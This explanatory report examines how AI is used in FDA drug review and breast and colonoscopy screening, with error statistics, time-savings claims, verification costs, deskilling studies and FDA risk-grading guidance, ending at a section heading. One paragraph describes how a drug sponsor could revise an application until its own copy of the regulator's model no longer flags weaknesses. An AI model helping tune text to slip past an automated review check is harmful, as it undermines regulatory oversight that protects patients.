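# AI in drug review and radiology: the oversight needed before regulators and hospitals rely on it

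## What drug reviewers and radiologists decide, and what AI does for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps experts review new drugs and read medical scans. Drug reviewers are scientists at a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), who assess a company's evidence that a drug is safe, effective and well made. Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other images. Reviewers have begun to use language models to search, summarise and draft text. Radiologists use image models to flag suspicious scans, sort scans and, in a few cases, report on them. Oversight of these systems includes testing before use, human checks during use, monitoring afterwards and rules on who is responsible for errors. How much oversight a system needs depends on what the expert was deciding and which part of that work the system takes over.

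This report uses the term "AI". US federal pages have used "super intelligence" instead since September 2026, when an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed the official term. The order kept the statutory definition, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### From application to decision

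A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, called the drug's sponsor, sends the FDA a new drug application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, agency staff then decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the proposed labelling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods ensure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

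*Content and format of an NDA*, the federal rule in the eCFR, requires the application to contain an index, a summary, technical sections, tables of patient data, individual case report forms, drug samples and labelling. Five technical sections cover manufacture, animal studies, how the body absorbs and clears the drug, the clinical trials, and their statistics. Drugs against infections need a sixth, on microbiology. The sponsor has to report every study it ran, including trials it stopped early, and anything relevant it learned from other sources, including unpublished papers. The clinical section must also explain why the drug's benefits exceed its risks, so reviewers receive the sponsor's interpretation along with the data.

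Drug reviewers first check that the application is complete, and can refuse to file it if it isn't. Once it is filed, the team has 6 to 10 months to review it, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. The FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* divides the work by discipline. A medical officer reviews the clinical studies. A statistician checks whether each trial followed its protocol and analysis plan, and runs further analyses. A toxicologist reviews the animal studies, clinical pharmacologists review the studies of dose and absorption, and chemists, biologists and microbiologists review the manufacturing. Much of this work is rechecking. For example, an older FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes a medical reviewer who reanalyses the sponsor's clinical data, gets a different result and passes it to the statistician for another analysis. Meanwhile, inspectors visit trial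 sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data.

Each reviewer writes an evaluation. The FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a staff manual, requires a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer's recommendation to write a second review explaining why. The division director also writes a review. All reviews must be final before the agency acts. A project manager collects them in an "action package", and a senior official signs either an approval or a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies preventing approval.

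The written review matters because it holds the reasons for the decision. A federal rule, as published by FindLaw, requires the file on every significant FDA decision to include the recommendations of the individual employees who handled the matter, and to show significant differences of opinion and how they were resolved. Authors must sign and date their documents, and nobody may alter a document once it is complete. A staff memorandum outside the file has no status. The rule does not govern how the signer produced the text, so a paragraph drafted by a language model becomes part of the agency's stated reasoning once an employee signs the document.

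That record had become harder to read before language models arrived. In June 2019 the FDA announced that it would replace the separate reviews for each discipline with a single integrated one. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, asked for the individual reviewers' documents behind the review of the drug Balversa and sued when the FDA didn't answer. The group says the FDA then replied that it had no such documents, and the group dropped the case. An outsider can't easily tell from a shared text which reviewer thought what, and would find it even harder to pick out a model's contribution.

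### How two people read a mammogram

Breast screening involves a much narrower and very frequent decision. A woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a reader decides whether to recall her for further assessment or return her to routine screening.

In England two people read every mammogram. Under the national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, this double reading is mandatory and each reader should report at least 5,000 cases a year. Readers may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, the staff who otherwise take the images. They should have the woman's earlier mammograms available. Services can choose to hide the first reader's opinion from the second, but the paperwork sometimes reveals it. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step known as arbitration. Some services also arbitrate when both readers see something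 abnormal, so that they recall fewer healthy women. Arbitration doesn't catch cancers that both readers miss.

Many European breast screening programmes use two readers, while in the United States one reader with computer assistance is more common. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading over single reading. They also suggest AI support for the two readers, but suggest against replacing them with a single reader supported by AI. Both AI recommendations are conditional, and the guideline panel graded the evidence for them as very low certainty.

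Screening programmes have an advantage over drug regulators because they find out about many of their misses. They count interval cancers, which are cancers that appear after a normal result and before the next scheduled screen. A wrong sentence in a drug review may surface years later or never, and if it did surface, it would be hard to trace to a faulty summary.

### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how well any such test works. Prevalence is the share of the people examined who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. A false alarm is a flag on a healthy person. The European Commission (2019), in the evidence tables for its advice on double reading, worked out what these mean for 1,000 women of whom 7 have breast cancer:

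| Per 1,000 women screened | Two readers | One reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 6 | 5 |
| Cancers missed | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 40 | 50 |
| Healthy women left unflagged | 953 | 943 |

Cancer prevalence here is 0.7%, or 7 in 1,000 women. Two readers have a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 75% and 95% for a single reader. Among 1,000 women, the single reader flags 55, of whom only 5 have cancer. The other 50 are false positives, about 5% of the 993 women without cancer.

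The evidence that two readers find more cancers than one is stronger than the evidence that they raise fewer false alarms. The counts come from three studies of film mammography, an older technique. When the Commission pooled a partly different set of studies, two readers again found more cancers (497 against 460 per 100,000 mammograms) and missed fewer that appeared as interval cancers (172 against 220). But they raised more false alarms (5,983 against 5,540), though the margin of error for that result includes no difference.

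The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how common cancer is among the patients. If the single reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, examined 1,000 patients of whom 100 had cancer, the reader would flag 75 people with cancer and 45 without it. Most flags would be right, whereas in screening ten out of eleven are wrong. A model that looks precise on a test set with many cancers can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a screening clinic. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because software that called every mammogram normal would be correct for 993 of the 1,000 women screened but would find no cancer.

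Sensitivity also depends on which cancers count as missed. According to the English guidance *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more develop an interval cancer. If all three count as misses, sensitivity is 75%. But about 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and excluding those raises sensitivity to about 94%. Comparing sensitivity figures from two studies therefore requires knowing how long each study followed its patients and which later cancers it counted.

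### Image models and language models

An image model is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values. Developers run it on past scans with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the network's scores for diseased and healthy scans are as far apart as possible. The network then scores each new scan, and the software flags the scan if the score is above a threshold.

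Someone has to choose that threshold. A lower one catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A maker can therefore quote almost any sensitivity for the same model, so the figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

Radiology accounted for about three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2026, El Espectador reports. The networks rarely show how they reached a score, so a radiologist who disagrees has little reasoning to check. Their errors also differ from human ones. In the same article, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. He would still keep the radiologist, who would catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. Whether the pair does better than either alone depends on how they work together, which accuracy figures for the model alone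 don't measure.

Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a document from all the text before it, and the model writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Its writing is fluent whether or not any source supports it. A statement that the model presents as fact but that its sources don't support is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. To tie answers to real documents, most systems for professional use add retrieval, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and supplies them to the model along with the question. Tools for regulators' staff, such as the FDA's Elsa, are text systems of this kind.

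Retrieval reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it, and the search may miss a passage that matters. Drug reviewers will probably find such an omission harder to notice than a fabrication, because they can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but a safety summary that leaves out a death gives them nothing to check. The passages that the search does find pose a subtler risk. An application is full of the sponsor's own summaries, and a model that condenses them will repeat the sponsor's argument for the drug.

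To measure a summary's sensitivity, a tester would have to list beforehand everything it should contain and then count what is missing. This takes expert time for every document, whereas a screening programme can check flags against biopsies and later diagnoses.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. If a reviewer asks whether a drug harms the liver, a plain language model returns one answer. An agent can search the drug application, open the laboratory tables, write and run a short program to count abnormal results, and use the output to choose its next step. This lets it carry out tasks with many steps, but it also creates more places where an error can go unnoticed. If the agent picks the wrong table at the second step, the later calculations may be flawless, and a reviewer who sees only the final answer has no reason to doubt it.

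### The sponsor's AI and the regulator's AI

People often confuse two uses of AI in drug regulation. A sponsor may use a model to produce evidence, for instance to predict which dose will work or measure an outcome in a trial. A regulator may use a model to read the evidence the sponsor submits.

Most published rules and figures concern drug sponsors' use of AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. These were applications and other filings from companies, so the figure doesn't measure how much FDA staff use AI. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance also advises industry on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions. The FDA's drug centre set up an AI Council in 2024, which oversees the centre's internal AI tools as well as its policy towards sponsors. The agency's website has separate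 headings for innovation by companies and AI in the agency's own work (FDA, 2026).

A reviewer can question the output of a sponsor's model, reanalyse the data or ask for another study, because that output is in the application. But if the reviewer's own model is wrong, the check itself is faulty, and the sponsor may never hear of it. Even good rules for sponsors' models don't address errors in the reviewer's model.

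### Degrees of reliance

The same software can support an expert lightly or replace the expert's judgement altogether. These five arrangements run from least to most reliance:

| What the model does | In drug review | In breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Locates a passage, which the reviewer then reads | Marks a region, which the reader then judges |
| Interprets | Summarises a study that the reviewer also opens | Marks a region and grades how suspicious it is |
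| Drafts | Writes part of the review for the reviewer to correct and sign | Writes a report for the radiologist to correct and sign |
| Directs attention | Ranks the documents that a reviewer should open | Selects the scans that get a second reader |
| Acts alone | Supplies text that enters the review with no check against the source | Reports a scan as normal with no human reader |

Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, describes its industry's history in similar steps. Early products only marked regions, and produced too many false alarms. Almost all modern ones also grade suspicion, and work alongside a radiologist. Vara now has European certification, a form of device clearance, for a product that performs autonomous triage, which means the AI reports clearly normal mammograms by itself and sends all others to a radiologist. This is commercially attractive because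 screening programmes pay to have each mammogram read twice, and by Vara's figure about 97% are normal. Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately.

In radiology, someone has to apply for permission to leave the radiologist out, and everyone knows which scans no person has seen. A busy drug reviewer can skip the human check without ever deciding to remove it, by signing an AI-drafted summary without opening the study behind it. Officially, the process still includes that check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this more likely.

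## Deciding whether AI should take on the task: the case for and against

Before adopting AI, a regulator or hospital has to decide whether the expected gain is real and justifies the new risks. FDA officials mostly promise that AI will save reviewers' time. Supporters in radiology promise that it will save time and reduce missed diseases. Most of the evidence for time savings comes from the people who introduced or sell the tools. The best-known evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills comes from one study of a medical procedure outside radiology.

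### Time savings at the FDA

At a 2026 conference of the Food and Drug Law Institute, FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the guidance, regulatory history and submissions they needed for a review. The law firm Skadden, which reported the remark in advice to regulated companies, cites no study to support it. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that AI cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes in early pilot projects, but doesn't name the tasks or explain how they were timed. When Elsa launched in June 2025, Marty Makary, FDA commissioner until May 2026, said a reviewer had told him that two to three days' work now took six minutes.

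No outside body appears to have checked these figures. Some FDA employees told the news outlet STAT that Elsa struggled with simple tasks and saved little time, according to BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. They were describing the first version, which the FDA has since upgraded several times. The agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, says regular use of generative AI rose from about 1% of staff in early 2025 to more than 80%. That suggests many people find it useful for something, but it doesn't measure hours saved.

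The ten-day figure is also ambiguous. If staff worked on the task for ten full eight-hour days, or 4,800 minutes, AI made it 240 times faster. But the saving in labour could be small if the ten days included time when a document sat in a queue.

If gathering information takes half of a reviewer's time, a tool that did all of it perfectly could at most halve the time a review takes.

### A smaller workforce

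The FDA lost about 3,500 people in early 2025, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Its drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year and its biologics centre a net loss of 224, according to agency hiring data that Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*. The FDA said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to Gingery (2026) in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*. By the end of September 2026, the drug centre had gained only 10 people and the biologics centre had lost another 36.

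The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Vacancies are a weaker measure of the damage than headcount, because the agency had many before the cuts. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that an earlier chief of staff counted about 2,000 when the agency had more than 19,000 employees. In 2016 the drug centre alone had 700 (KFF Health News, *FDA's Drug Approval Team Copes With 700 Unfilled Jobs*).

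These staffing figures come largely from the FDA itself, though journalists checked one related claim. When the agency announced 1,050 planned hires, Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers* found no open FDA positions on the government's official job board.

To fill the gap, AI would have to cut the time each review takes by roughly 20%, so that four-fifths of the reviewers could handle the same workload. If gathering information takes half of the review time, AI would have to cut gathering time by 40%, even after counting the time staff spend checking its output. That target is plausible, but none of the published figures show whether the FDA has reached it.

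### What checking costs

When the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 in May, it responded to worries about errors by stating that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and outputs (FDA, 2026). Checking all of this thoroughly takes time, and officials' figures don't show whether they counted that time.

In an invented example, a language model drafts part of a clinical review and saves the reviewer 6 hours of drafting. The draft contains 400 factual statements. Checking each one against its source takes a minute, or 6 hours 40 minutes in total, so the reviewer loses 40 minutes overall. To break even, the reviewer would have to check each statement in 54 seconds.

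Other ways of checking give different results:

| What the reviewer checks | Checking time | Net result | Statements left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, one minute each | 6 h 40 min | Loses 40 min | 0 |
| All 400, 30 seconds each | 3 h 20 min | Saves 2 h 40 min | 0 |
| 100 high-stakes statements, one minute each | 1 h 40 min | Saves 4 h 20 min | 300 |
| 100 high-stakes statements, three minutes each | 5 h | Saves 1 h | 300 |
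| 100 high-stakes statements and 50 others at random, one minute each | 2 h 30 min | Saves 3 h 30 min | 250 |

Software that shows the source passage beside each statement might cut the time to 30 seconds. But a reviewer who reads only that passage can miss a qualification on the next page.

Checking only high-stakes statements saves the most time, but if 2% of the other 300 are false, six false statements enter the review. The reviewer also has to know in advance which statements matter. The number of patients who left a trial may look routine, but it matters if they left because the drug made them ill. Also checking a random 50 of the 300 would catch at least one of the six errors about two times in three, and the reviewer would then know to check the rest.

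None of these methods detects what the draft left out. The reviewer might also have spent some of the 6 hours saved learning about the drug by reading. People miss errors even when they look for them, and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School told BioSpace that the fabrications that remain when a model uses retrieval may be harder to spot.

Supporters can fairly reply that many tasks need far less checking than a draft does. If a model finds a passage, the reviewer checks it by reading it. The FDA's medical policy office uses AI to sort public comments on its guidance, and a misfiled comment usually does little harm. The argument that AI saves time is therefore much stronger for searching and sorting than for drafting.

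### Judgement, secrets and the legal record

Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, said at the same 2026 conference that a model may count 100 papers that find a substance dangerous and three that do not, without accounting for whether the three were better studies. It may also give a different answer when someone repeats the question. A reviewer who starts from the model's summary could treat its count as a conclusion. Makary argues in favor of the tools, saying that staff who spend less time on tedious work have more time for science. But that depends on how managers use the hours saved, and at an understaffed agency they may assign more reviews instead.

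Trade secrets raise a separate problem. The FDA is not allowed to use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. Yet it has merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and has begun connecting Elsa to it. Skadden warns that staff could now combine files that clumsy old systems kept separate, and that the affected company might never know.

The FDA replies that Elsa doesn't train on companies' data. This addresses the danger that the model learns a secret in training and later reveals it, but a model can also retrieve a confidential file and use it in an answer without any training. Officials' better reply to this second danger is that their system records where information came from and controls access across the agency's centres. Those records would help an investigator after a leak, but controls between centres don't separate two competitors whose drugs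 are reviewed in the same centre.

The agency also uses AI to black out confidential passages in documents before releasing them to the public, and officials report 98% accuracy. If that means the model catches 98% of confidential passages, the agency would publish one in 50 unless a person caught it.

The legal basis is unsettled too. When a company challenges an FDA decision in court, the agency produces the record behind it. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI contributed to the decision, it might be impossible to know how the agency reached it. The FDA could answer that a named official still signs the decision and gives reasons that a court can examine. That answer works well if the model only found documents, but it is less convincing if the model wrote the reasons and the official barely changed them.

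The sponsor and the regulator may use similar models on the same application. Skadden advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing, and STAT reported in 2025 that Elsa was based on Claude, a model that companies can also use. A sponsor could revise a passage until its own copy of the model no longer flagged it, and the regulator's copy might then miss the same weakness. There is a good case for checking applications with AI before filing, since it also removes honest mistakes before they waste a reviewer's time, and sponsors have always tried to anticipate reviewers' questions. The risk is greatest when the regulator relies on the model's analysis of the text, and smaller when a statistician reanalyses the patient data.

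### The case for AI in radiology

Most places have too few radiologists, according to *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models how AI will change each of a radiologist's tasks. The profession is growing, and El Espectador reports a projected increase of 26% or more over three decades. But the number of scans is growing too, and the workforce model predicts that the extra scans will probably offset AI's productivity gains over the next five years. It also predicts that the detection and triage tools already on the market will hardly reduce workloads, while tools that draft reports or take over whole groups of scans will reduce them more. The shortage is therefore a better reason to buy tools of the second kind than to buy, for example, software that marks lung nodules, which a hospital shouldn't expect to replace a missing radiologist.

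Breast screening offers a more specific opportunity because few of the women screened have anything wrong. Trial data support Vara's figure of about 97% normal mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that readers in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, recalled 2.0% of women without AI and 2.2% with it. They therefore judged about 98% of mammograms normal. The European figures in the previous section imply about 95%, so the share varies between programmes. In all of them, readers spend most of their time on healthy women. These percentages don't establish whether software can pick out those women without including some who have cancer.

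Supporters also point to human error. El Espectador gives an estimated average error rate of 3% to 5% in diagnostic imaging, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. The 40 million figure seems to come from multiplying the rate by roughly a billion scans rather than from a count of errors. The rate also combines very different kinds of error. In the European figures, a single reader misjudges 52 of every 1,000 women, or about 5%. Fifty of those errors are false alarms and two are missed cancers. An AI system could therefore halve the overall error rate and still miss more cancers than the reader did.

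### False alerts and overdiagnosis

Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz argues for pairing AI with radiologists. AI will sometimes make mistakes that no radiologist would, so his case depends on the radiologist recognising a few wrong answers among many right ones. Nina Kottler, who leads AI work at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, also sees the opposite danger, that a radiologist may start to dismiss the tool's correct warnings after one ridiculous false alarm.

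Detection and triage tools can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which alerts are real, Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). In the same article, Rad AI, which sells report-drafting software, claims to save about an hour in a nine-hour shift. But a radiologist has to check the drafted text too, so its customers face the problem in the invented example above. Better evidence comes from MASAI, where AI reduced the reading workload 44% by changing how many people read each scan, which a hospital can't do by adding alerts to its existing routine.

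Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Better detection can make it more common, and patients may then get treatment they don't need. MASAI found more cancers with AI but, as Sánchez notes, did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The additional cancers may include both dangerous ones caught early and harmless ones, and the detection rate alone can't show how many there are of each.

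The same difficulty arises in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 36.7% to 44.7%. The gain for advanced growths was much smaller, from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI also led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, and warns that this may bring extra procedures and anxiety without preventing cancer.

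### Loss of skill

An expert who relies on AI may become worse at the work needed to check it. The main evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible polyps on the screen but was active only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

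Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

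Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, takes the result as a warning about what happens when a cyber-attack or system failure makes AI unavailable. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* includes her comments along with objections from Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

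A Norwegian trial with a different design found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
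| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors work alone again, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding. Hospitals that use AI permanently are closer to the Polish case, so the Norwegian result gives them only limited reassurance. Neither study tested radiologists.

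In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors use their attention for something more valuable. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice without it. That is sensible, but the practice takes up some of the time that AI saves. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant to raise a hypothesis, and called for rigorous trials.

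The evidence for drug reviewers is even less direct. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The trial tested how well people learned something new rather than whether they lost an existing skill, so it is perhaps most relevant to junior reviewers, who learn the job partly by doing the reading that a model would now do for them.

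### Choosing the comparison

The case for AI depends on what it would replace. FDA officials compare Elsa, the agency's language model, with staff who searched dozens of separate systems by hand. But merging those systems would have saved time even with an ordinary search engine, so a fair test of Elsa would give the merged data to reviewers working with and without it.

Hiring is another alternative. The drug centre's director said in June 2026 that departures had returned to their historical rate, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*. New reviewers would add independent judgement as well as time, but they are arriving slowly, according to the figures for September.

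In radiology, a European screening programme should compare AI with two readers, many American clinics should compare it with one, and a hospital with a long backlog should compare it with leaving scans unread for weeks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if doctors who are used to AI perform worse without it, a trial that uses them as its control group will exaggerate AI's benefit.

Delay also harms patients who are waiting for drugs that work. So far the FDA's staff losses have caused less delay than one might expect. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counts 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, compared with 85 a year earlier. Analysts at the bank Jefferies said in October that the agency was generally meeting its deadlines. AI may have helped, or the remaining staff may have worked harder, but the published figures don't distinguish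 between the two. The figures may also understate the damage from the staff losses, since decisions reflect work done months earlier.

Before adopting an AI system, a decision-maker has to judge whether using it, with all the checking it needs, would be better than having the experts work without it. The decision-maker also has to compare it with spending the same money on staff or simpler software, and with making patients wait.

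## Stating the use and grading the risk before any testing

A test can only show that a model is good enough for a particular job. Before testing, someone therefore has to write down what the job is, including how the model's answer will be used and what else the expert will look at. They then have to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most detailed official method for doing this in drug regulation. It is written for sponsors whose evidence comes partly from AI, but a regulator or hospital could apply the same method to its own tools.

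### The seven steps

The FDA recommends that a sponsor:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the exact role the model's output plays in answering that question and what other evidence is used with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
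7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The first three steps determine how demanding the others should be. The FDA may want only minimal information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may want a full account of the design, the training data, how the developer kept the test data separate, and the performance figures with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The agency also urges sponsors to discuss the risk grade and the plan with its staff early, which gives someone outside the company a chance to object to a grade that is too low.

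If a model fails at step 7, the sponsor can test it more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach or give up the proposed use. The sponsor can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, which lowers the risk without improving the model.

### Influence and consequence

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. This second rating doesn't depend on the model's role, because a wrong decision does the same damage whatever caused it. A sponsor can therefore lower the risk grade by relying less on the model, but not by arguing that the model is accurate, which the later steps are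 meant to establish.

One of the FDA's invented examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline information, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's prediction alone would determine who stays, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly, so the consequence is high too, and the model risk is high.

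The FDA's example stops before testing, but some invented numbers show why a high risk grade should bring strict tests. Suppose the sponsor tries the model on 400 past participants, 8 of whom had the reaction, and the model flags 7 of the 8. Its sensitivity is 87.5%, but with so few reactions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to almost 100%, so the model might miss half of the people in danger.

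In the FDA's other example, an AI camera checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the camera's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

The sample protects well against a camera that misreads every vial, but much less against occasional errors. If 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 were underfilled and the manufacturer measured 20, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. Additional evidence should lower a model's influence rating only if it can detect the errors that matter.

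The measurement also works because it doesn't depend on the camera. A drug reviewer who finds a model's summary convincing has no such independent evidence until they open the data.

The Duke Margolis Institute for Health Policy told the FDA that the draft's examples show risks to patients rather than to the information behind a regulatory decision, and suggested adding more, RAPS reports. An example of a misleading safety analysis would be particularly useful, since such an analysis harms patients only through the regulator's decision.

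The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Covington. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and even a final version would contain recommendations that sponsors could depart from.

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, and management of the model throughout its life. The FDA says they are intended for industry and product developers. The principles are short and give no method for grading risk, so a sponsor still needs something like the draft guidance to apply them.

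### Generative AI in medical devices

Medical devices have their own rules, and generative AI, which produces new text or images, doesn't fit them well. A generative device can accept almost any question and may give a different answer when asked the same one again. It can also change when another company updates the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists these as the FDA's reasons for considering a new approach. Software that drafts radiology reports is generative, unlike most image models that score mammograms.

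The FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. The paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds that apparently none is generative. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, describes UpDoc as having a conversational interface that runs on a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as generative.

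The discussion paper grades risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a score for future heart disease, through advising a specific action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the grade. The FDA also counts unnecessary emergency department visits as harm, so a device can't get a good grade by sending everyone there.

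Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the resemblance to the drug guidance's matrix. The consequence ratings are nearly the same, but influence differs from independence. A risk score that recommends nothing rates lowest on independence, yet it has high influence if it is the only thing a hurried doctor looks at. A hospital that grades its own tools would do well to rate both.

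#### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering an assessment for open-ended devices modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. It reasons that nobody can test such a device on every possible question, just as medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every possible patient.

The first stage is benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic. As Innolitics describes it, the FDA proposes ten areas to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope, indicates uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, and gives consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. Developers would also have to show that agents stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. They would test the finished product, because instructions and safeguards added to a language model can change its behaviour.

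The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five options. The least demanding uses past patients' data. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but staff don't see its answers. Actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge the device's answers on real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

Exams for doctors sample a few topics, and examiners assume that a candidate who does well on those knows most of the others. That assumption is less safe for language models, which can fail easy questions after answering hard ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to general "competency" and proposes testing each clinical task that a device is meant to perform. Testing each task would suit a device with a narrow purpose, but it is harder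 to do for one that will answer whatever a patient types.

#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

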